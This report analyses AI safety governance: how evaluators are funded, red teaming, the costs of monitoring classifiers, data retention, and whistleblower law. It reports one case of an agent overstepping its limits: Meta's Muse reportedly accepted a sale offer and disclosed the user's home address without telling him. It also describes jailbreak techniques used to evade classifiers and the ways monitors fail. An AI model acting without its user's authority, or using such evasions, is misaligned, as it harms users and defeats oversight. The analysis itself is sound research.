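An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations but can't accept any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, according to METR's *Why donate?*. The rule excludes some of the people most interested in METR's work, but many of them own shares in companies it assesses.

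METR still depends on developers for access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked a report could offer less of both next time. A law giving evaluators a right of access, which Amodei has proposed, could solve this problem in a way that donations can't.

Commercial evaluators can't turn down fees. Fees also let them hire testers without waiting for a donor, which matters when talent is scarce. Being paid by the developer creates a conflict of interest, but it is smaller if the developer pays the full fee in advance and the contract lets the evaluator publish its findings. It would be smaller still if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator and paid it from a common fund. In its account of the biology trial, METR suggests that AI companies could pool money for future trials.

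The 2025 trial came close to this. Its funders were the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. AI companies clearly had an interest in a finding that their models gave novices little help, but the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and the funders had no authority over its design. The safeguards were weaker for publication. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that an advisory board would review the results before release, and two of the board's ten members represented funders. A review is sensible for research that could help someone make a virus, but a board with no funders on it would have been better. The board did authorise publication.

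Taxpayers fund government institutes, so a developer can't threaten their income. Britain's October 2026 budget gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The government also announced £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, which will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they could make the government reluctant to quarrel with two companies whose models its institute tests.

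### Red teaming for show

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming verges on "security theater" when companies or governments offer it as the answer to every risk. All six exercises they studied found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisations published specific examples in only half the cases, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the faults. The researchers still see some value in the exercises, because each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

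A release after a red-team exercise doesn't necessarily mean the developer ignored the testers, because it may have fixed what they found. The six cases are also old, and developers have since held back models because of safety concerns, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The criticism that red teaming is too narrow is less dated. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on technical weaknesses in models, when they should think critically about whether a proposed solution is sound. A team with that broader task might have asked whether OpenAI should train GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings at all.

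Setting the scope in advance makes it harder to arrange an exercise that the model is bound to pass. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers to answer beforehand, such as which version they will test, what dangers they are looking for, how much risk is acceptable and how much time testers will have. The biology trial shows that a plan set in advance can still be adjusted. The researchers lowered the threshold for successful virus production after the laboratory work had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, and they disclosed the change.

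Publishing the results would let outsiders judge how hard the testers tried. OpenAI and Anthropic both require bounty participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it gives permission to reveal them. It makes sense to keep a working attack secret, but a company could safely publish how many hours testers spent, how many attacks succeeded and how long repairs took. Feffer and colleagues think costs are also fairly safe to disclose, and that disclosing them would help outside groups plan their own exercises.

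The hardest change is to give testers the power to stop a release. Feffer and colleagues warn that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a model be blocked, while an external team may recommend it but lack the authority to enforce it. A company could avoid this by promising beforehand that a particular result, such as a universal jailbreak within the first 500 hours of testing, would postpone the launch until it had fixed the fault and repeated the test. Testers then wouldn't have to persuade executives who had already chosen a date. In the 5% case, a one-week postponement would cost more than seven times the whole testing budget above, so it would be hard to accuse a company that kept this promise of testing only for show.

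## What post-deployment monitoring costs

A red team finishes its work on a model, but monitoring has to continue for as long as customers use it, because attackers keep changing their methods. In Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company says it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers to reflect how people use its models. The cost of monitoring recurs every month and grows with the number of users, so cutting it saves a company money every month, compared with a one-time saving from cutting a red team.

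### From automatic filters to incident response

Monitoring works in layers. Each layer generally handles fewer cases than the one before and costs more per case.

The first layer of monitoring is classifiers, which check exchanges automatically. In the version Anthropic published in early 2025, one classifier examines the user's prompt. Another scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word) as the model produces it, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to get past its safeguards, compared with 14% for a model without the classifiers. The software around a classifier can also fail. In an earlier exercise, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

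A filter that checks one answer at a time can miss an agent that does damage through a long series of ordinary-looking commands. Developers therefore use other models to examine an agent's actions and written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Monitoring the reasoning also takes more computing, because the record of a long task can be many times longer than a chat.

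Human reviewers check what the software flags. They may have to decide whether a question about a toxin came from a toxicologist or a poisoner. Under Anthropic's general policy, the company can keep flagged content for up to two years and let reviewers it has approved read that content through a logged process, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026).

Threat investigators look for patterns across many sessions and accounts. A thief with a stolen password may send requests that each look normal. Anthropic gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request until one gets through. Investigators can't recognise either pattern without records of earlier requests.

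The last layer is incident response. OpenAI has a standard plan for sorting incidents by urgency, investigating them and reporting them to outsiders, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Automated monitors, employees and users can raise an incident. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover a model's abilities only after launch and have to withdraw, retrain or modify it "at significant expense", as The New Republic (2026) reports.

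### What the published figures measure

The 20% overhead that OpenAI announced in August 2026 applies mostly to research, not to monitoring customers. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts it at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

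After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI widened its monitoring to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it covered every use with tools. If the automated investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule requires someone to be on call at night, and the 20% doesn't include that staffing.

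Constantin reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the new system. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its computing the system covers. If it covered a quarter, for instance, the overhead would be 5% of the total.

Anthropic's figures do relate to customers. Its first classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, and the later version adds about 1%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The company reached the lower figure in several steps, the first of which increased the computing needed.

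Attackers had found ways past the original pair of classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden question across a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic responded with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question, which used 50% more computing power than the original pair.

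Next, Anthropic added a first-stage classifier that used less compute and passed only about 10% of traffic to the more compute-intensive one. Finally, it replaced the first-stage classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the model already produces. In Anthropic's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. The table shows the results Anthropic reports for each design.

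| Design | Computing overhead relative to the original design | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

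3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%, so the two publications roughly agree. The saving in computing is more certain than the gain in safety, because the testers found only one serious weakness in the final design and two in the second. A few more discoveries could change how the designs rank on safety.

Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same classifier would add a higher percentage to the cost of a small one. These classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They don't check whether an agent has exceeded its instructions, so the 1% doesn't show that OpenAI is overpaying at 20%.

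Still, the saving is large at the scale of a frontier developer. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At most about $3 billion of it went to serving customers. A 23.7% overhead on $3 billion would be about $710 million, and a 1% overhead would be $30 million. Anthropic spent about $350 million on computing for safety research in the same six months, by the earlier rough estimate. So a developer that had to run the original classifiers on everything could save more by improving them than it spent on computing for safety research.

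Commercial pressure can therefore encourage safety research that makes a required safeguard cheaper. It can also influence which safeguards a company considers practical. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers described the 23.7% overhead as compatible with practical use. A year later, when presenting a cheaper system, they wrote that the old system's cost and refusals had limited its viability.

### A worked example

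Suppose a company's customers run 100 million sessions a month, and each one costs $0.50 in computing. The company spends $50 million a month on computing before any monitoring. Monitoring with a 20% overhead adds $10 million a month.

The monitors flag 0.1% of sessions, or 100,000. Reviewers spend ten minutes on each and cost $60 an hour, which adds $1 million. The table shows how the cost varies with the overhead and the share of sessions flagged.

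| Overhead | Sessions flagged | Computing | Human review | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| 20% | 1% | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| 1% | 1% | $0.5 million | $10 million | $10.5 million |

Cutting the computing overhead to 1% saves $9.5 million a month, but flagging ten times as many sessions uses up nearly all of that saving. Once the computing is cheap, most of the cost depends on how suspicious a session has to be before a person reviews it. If each reviewer works 140 hours a month, the company needs about 120 reviewers at the lower flagging rate and about 1,200 at the higher one.

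The monthly $11 million in the first row is more than the $8.8 million testing budget imagined earlier for a whole release. Over a year it comes to $132 million if usage stays the same, and about $235 million if the number of sessions grows by 10% a month.

The benefit of extra review is harder to judge. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100 million sessions are serious attempts at misuse, and that flagging 0.1% of sessions catches 900 of them while flagging 1% catches 950. At the lower rate, human review costs about $1,100 for each attempt caught. Moving to the higher rate catches 50 more for an extra $9 million, or $180,000 each. That extra spending is well worth it if one of the 50 is a plan for a biological attack, but poor value if they are all clumsy phishing emails.

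A manager can't tell which it would be without paying for the review. The $9 million would appear in the accounts immediately, while the 50 missed cases might never be discovered. The company could save the money by raising the threshold for a flag, and customers and regulators probably wouldn't notice. There would also be fewer alerts, which could look like an improvement.

### False alarms, refusals and slower answers

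In this example, 99.1% of flags are false alarms at the lower rate and 99.9% at the higher one. Reviewers who see a thousand harmless sessions for each dangerous one may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, so extra flags can make reviews worse as well as more expensive.

Classifiers that block answers also block some legitimate customers' requests. Anthropic's first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. If each session in the example were a single request, that would mean 380,000 extra refusals a month. The newer system refused 0.05% of requests when Anthropic ran it on a month of real traffic, which would mean 50,000 refusals a month in the example.

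Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system. But in its comparison of the four designs, the older design had a refusal rate of 0.073% after the researchers set it up again with a different threshold. The drop from that rate is about 32%, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. Anthropic found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biology laboratory might therefore be refused every day while an accounting firm is never refused. Losing the laboratory as a customer would cost the developer little revenue, but the model would no longer reach some of the people with the best uses for it.

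Monitoring can also slow a model down. A delay of a tenth of a second is trivial in a chat, but it adds 100 seconds to a programming task if an agent waits for a check at each of 1,000 steps. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by checking an answer while the customer reads it, but the customer may see the start of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. Checking an agent's actions afterwards is also faster, though by then the agent may have deleted files.

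### Thirty days of logs

Of everything monitoring requires, customers have most openly resisted data retention. Many large businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and answers but doesn't store them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would store all prompts and answers for Mythos and Fable, its most capable models, for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

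The rule overrode existing agreements, with no way to opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it. Many businesses still declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

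Anthropic expected the rule to lose it business. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (2026), Metz quotes the company's admission that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic thought it was most likely to lose business if competitors didn't adopt a similar rule. OpenAI didn't, and in August it promised that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero retention.

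Anthropic also discusses the problem in its prospectus. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons Anthropic grew more slowly in the third quarter. Nobody has published a figure for the lost sales.

On September 1, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and began releasing an early version on November 23. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for 15 minutes at a time. If it finds something suspicious, the customer gets an alert with details and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't see the conversation.

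Customers' complaints probably did more to make Anthropic back down than OpenAI's announcement of less intrusive monitoring. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) describes OpenAI's offer first and Anthropic's change second, which could suggest a race to the bottom. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was developing the new system only one day after OpenAI's announcement, so the work must have started earlier. Still, a customer's complaint carries more weight when the customer can buy from someone else.

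The customers also had good reasons to object. Banks and law firms would have had to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts before letting Anthropic hold confidential material, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026). Hackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

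The new system keeps much of the original protection, but it has weaknesses. If a criminal spreads an attack over accounts at several companies, each company will hold only part of the evidence. The customer also decides how to respond to alerts, which doesn't help if the person reading them is the one misusing the model. While customers waited for the system, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable without retention, so for those weeks it gave up a check that it had considered necessary in June.

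Anthropic isn't charging for the system, although it spent hundreds of hours developing an alternative with customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. OpenAI has announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which would report only the type of activity it detects, not the content. As of September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. An audit would give customers a better reason to accept monitoring than a promise from the company that sells the model.

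### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will also have to monitor how those systems perform after sale, in proportion to the risk, once the Act's rules for them take effect.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes full effect at the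 start of 2027.

None of these laws sets a minimum budget, a computing overhead or a number of reviewers. SB 53 makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but the developers write them. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so the company can decide how much to spend on those practices.

The reporting deadlines could discourage monitoring, because SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A developer with weak monitoring discovers fewer incidents and has fewer to report. The law would be harder to avoid if it also required developers to disclose what share of traffic they monitor, how many flags people review and how long it takes to respond.

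The New Republic points out that the California and New York laws cover catastrophes, not the smaller harms that consumers are more likely to suffer. Without telling the user, Meta's Muse agent reportedly accepted a low offer for something he was selling online and gave the buyer his home address. A company could monitor carefully enough to satisfy both laws and still miss an incident like this.

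### Companies that buy a model

A bank that buys access to Claude shares the monitoring with Anthropic. Anthropic runs the classifiers and probes, since only it has access to the model's internal activity. It can also compare attacks on different customers if it can see enough of their data.

Unlike Anthropic, the bank knows which employees may open a client's file, what an agent has permission to do and whether an answer about a loan is correct. An employee who asks for 10,000 customer records at midnight may look like any other user to Anthropic, but the bank can check whether he's supposed to be working on them.

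Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the bank also takes over the human review. This solves the privacy problem, because the bank's staff are already cleared to read confidential material, but it also shifts the cost from the developer to the bank. In the worked example, customers would pay the $1 million for reviewers, and the developer's accounts would show a saving even though the review was no more efficient.

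Large banks can manage this. Eight members of an industry group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi spent months helping Anthropic decide what a bank would need. But a small law firm may have nobody to read an alert on a Saturday night. Anthropic could offer such customers a paid review service, or let them name an outside firm to receive the alerts.

Companies that build a product on someone else's model also have to watch for problems the supplier isn't looking for. The supplier's classifier for biological weapons won't detect that a tutoring app is encouraging a teenager to stop eating, so the app's maker has to pay for that monitoring itself.

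A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers has to pay for all the monitoring itself. No supplier scans the traffic, combines evidence from other customers or switches the model off. The company avoids the dispute over data retention, but if it doesn't build its own filters and keep its own logs, nobody is likely to notice misuse until the damage appears somewhere else.

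## Contracts, reporting channels and legal protection

An employee may notice a danger that no monitoring system checks for, such as a test that a manager quietly dropped. Whether she speaks up depends partly on what she would risk by doing so. Her contract determines much of that risk, while the company's reporting rules and the law can reduce it.

### Shares and silence

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Suppose an engineer is granted $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns in protest after two years, she gives up $2 million, or $6 million if the share price has tripled. Leaving therefore costs her most when the company is growing fastest, which may also be when she is most worried that it is moving too fast.

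Vested shares can tie her to the company too. A private company's shares don't trade on an exchange, so staff generally have to wait for a sale that the company arranges or permits. OpenAI is still private. Anthropic listed in November 2026, which made its staff less dependent on such sales, though newly listed companies often make employees wait some months before selling.

Until May 2024, former OpenAI employees could also lose all their vested shares if they refused to sign the company's exit agreement or later broke it. Willison (2024) quotes Vox's description of the agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

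Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later counted the departures from OpenAI's safety staff, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested shares at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

Vox published its report on May 17. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as admitting he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published documents with his signature that gave the company broad power over employees' shares. The signature weakens his claim that he hadn't known, though it doesn't prove that he read the documents.

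His other defence, that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, matters less than it seems because a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. The secrecy clause also made it hard for employees to find out whether OpenAI had ever taken anyone's shares.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release covered agreements in which only the employee had promised not to criticise.

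The Information reports that whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate. Such contracts concern the SEC because one of its rules forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to it. The Information doesn't say what the SEC did with the complaint.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They also said whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

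The signatories wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to report a danger, quotes this demand in *AI Companies*.

Companies have since relaxed their restrictions on criticism. Anthropic now promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause exists. The second part of that promise rules out the secrecy in OpenAI's old agreement.

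OpenAI (2026) still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. A former tester can tell a newspaper that she thinks OpenAI rushed a launch, but she may break her contract if she hands over the test results that would prove it.

### Reporting inside the company

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. On January 12, 2026, it replaced the three-page original with a thirteen-page version (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy covers contractors as well as employees, and it accepts any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a law or company rule.

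Staff can report to the Compliance team directly, or anonymously through a hotline, the Integrity Line. Compliance reviews safety concerns with subject experts. It may then send a concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may instead take the concern no further if it concludes that the right people have already made the decision or are making it.

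OpenAI says its review of safety concerns isn't a formal investigation. It does investigate reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment. It aims to acknowledge those reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, so someone who objects to a launch planned for next week may not get an answer until after the launch.

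Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic had not published its internal policies on other misconduct, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports under the published policy went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer.

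Anthropic now also lets staff report to at least one executive who doesn't work under the officer. If the officer's own conduct is in question, the recipients must include a board member. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally about a possible breach before deciding whether to report it.

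Anthropic's board is therefore more certain to hear about a complaint, but OpenAI's channel accepts more kinds of complaint. Anthropic has a general forum for safety concerns, but what employees can report through its protected procedure depends on what its scaling policy requires. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause, so employees can no longer accuse it of breaching that pledge.

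Google said in a survey response that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral had published either none of their whistleblowing policies or only fragments.

AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for companies to publish these policies, with more than 35 signatories. One company, which The Information doesn't name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI discussed the criticisms with AIWI but said it was already revising its policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations. Among other remaining problems, the policy stated no right of appeal for employees, and it was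 unclear whether they could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate.

No major AI company regularly publishes how many concerns its staff report, how it resolves them, or how many of the people who raised them later left. Without this information, outsiders can judge the wording of a reporting policy but can't tell whether it works.

Some employees are sceptical of the official channels. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey said that using them would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said managers automatically learned if someone took whistleblowing training. These are a few anonymous accounts that a campaign group chose to publish, so they don't show how common such fears are.

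AIWI also warns that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, including about three quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021. Taken at face value, the two percentages would make internal reporters about six times as likely as other whistleblowers to suffer retaliation, but the true difference could be much smaller because the percentages describe different groups of people.

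The order in which someone reports can also affect her legal rights. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal finance law, doesn't protect a whistleblower from retaliation if she complains to her employer but not to the SEC.

### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law bars employers in any industry from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. The report can go to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

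SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, makes that protection more useful because it adds violations that employees can report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists several, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework, a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a failure to report a critical safety incident on time.

The second layer protects employees who warn of a danger even if the company has broken no law. It applies only to a "covered employee", which the statute defines as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (text published by FindLaw). The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

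A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
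- evade the control of its developer or user.

A covered employee can report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. In January 2026, AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy didn't explicitly promise monthly updates or quarterly sharing, though the company may do both in practice.

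Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom leads AIWI, stress how hard it is to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Under the text on FindLaw, the employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would make her colleagues afraid to speak up.

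The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating, 0.5 per cent of what Kokotajlo risked. The employee can also sue for damages, which may deter a company more. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that SB 53 lacks proper remedies. LawAI's reply is more convincing, because remedies in the existing labour code also apply.

The stronger criticism is about who qualifies for protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, supported an early draft partly because its protections were broad. But she told the San Francisco Public Press, for its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that legislators had "winnowed down" the final version to certain staff and certain threats. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most people whose work relates to AI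 safety, but a court could limit it to the team that handles catastrophic risks. Contractors generally fall outside both layers, although developers often hire them as red-teamers.

An employee needs only good faith to report anonymously through the internal channel, but she needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. The law doesn't forbid her employer from working out who she is, so she could use the channel correctly and still be unprotected if she is identified.

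### Europe and Congress

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and people who help someone report. It also protects some disclosures to the press. A person may go public if she has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. She may also do so if she has reason to fear that an authority would expose her to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence.

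The directive covers breaches of EU law. From August 2026, the AI Act extends it to breaches of the Act, and the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so releasing a model after doing little about a serious danger could be a breach.

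Six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public. They could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if it didn't act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and workers couldn't waive these rights by contract, according to Congress.wiki.

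Its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them have promised more oversight of AI companies. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

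### A lawful release that an employee thinks is dangerous

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has met every legal requirement and followed its own framework, but an employee believes its next model will cause a disaster. The table shows how California law would treat several versions of her warning, assuming she has reasonable cause for it.

| Who reports what, and to whom | Protected? |
|---|---|
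| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that the model could give expert help with a biological weapon that might kill thousands | Yes |
| A product engineer makes the same report | Only if a court considers her a covered employee |
| A contracted red-teamer makes the same report | No, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| The safety researcher reports that criminals could direct the model to shut down hospitals | Probably not, because people would be directing the attack |
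| The safety researcher gives any of these warnings to a newspaper | Not explicitly |

The fourth case is the oddest because as many people might die as in the first. The researcher would be protected if the model were likely to attack the hospitals without meaningful human oversight.

Her legal position improves if she finds that the company skipped a test its framework requires, because the release is then unlawful and any employee can report the breach to the authorities. Her protection therefore depends partly on how much the company has promised. If the framework is vague or has a competitor clause, she has less to report, so a company that loosens its commitments because of rivals can also weaken its employees' legal position.

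Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance would accept every warning in the table. But if the Safety Advisory Group has already considered the danger, Compliance can decide that the right people made the decision with enough information and end its review. At Anthropic, the employee could use the general forum for safety concerns, but she would have no breach of the scaling policy to report.

Legal protection also depends on where an employee works. According to OpenAI's policy, Irish law treats actions that endanger health or safety as wrongdoing, alongside criminal offences. An employee in Dublin might therefore be protected when giving a warning that would leave a colleague in San Francisco unprotected. The federal bill could narrow the gap, because it covers a company's poor response to a specific danger as well as breaches of the law.

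For now, the San Francisco engineer can resign, give up her unvested shares and say publicly that she thinks the model is dangerous. She would still have to keep the test results confidential, and the company could reply that she had misunderstood them.

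## What happened to people who raised concerns

An employee who objects to a launch risks her own position. The company might promote her but release the model unchanged, or dismiss her and then quietly fix the fault she found, so its treatment of her and its response to her concern need to be judged separately.

A company punishes an employee if it dismisses or demotes her, cuts her pay, takes away her work or blocks her promotion because she raised a concern. It rewards her if it promotes her or gives her more staff, computing power or authority for the same reason. It is indifferent if it leaves her position unchanged. As for the concern itself, the company can act on it, consider and reject it, or ignore it. Rejecting a concern can be reasonable, because some warnings are mistaken.

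It is often hard to show that a company punished an employee for raising a concern. Safety staff also lose their jobs for ordinary reasons, and a company that wanted to retaliate would probably cite one. Retaliation is a more likely explanation if the dismissal came soon after the complaint, if colleagues kept their jobs after doing whatever the company objected to, or if the company changed its explanation. Resignations are harder to interpret, since an employee may leave because her managers made the job impossible or because she thinks she can do more good elsewhere.

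### Studies of people who speak up

Most of the research is about ordinary software engineers and "responsible AI" staff, who look for problems such as bias in products. Few of these workers test frontier models for catastrophic dangers, but they face the same kind of launch deadlines.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Many said colleagues could treat it as a "taboo topic". Volunteers sometimes risked their careers to investigate models that were about to go to customers, and some had trouble getting credit for this in their performance reviews.

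By the definitions above, these companies were mostly indifferent to the people who raised concerns. They responded somewhat better to the concerns themselves, and in several cases set up a full-time team because of the volunteers' findings. But companies acted mainly when they feared bad publicity or legal trouble, so some practitioners asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

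Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees generally found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president was willing to back the team when an ethical issue got in the way of a launch. Frequent reorganisations, which left one intern with three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships these workers relied on.

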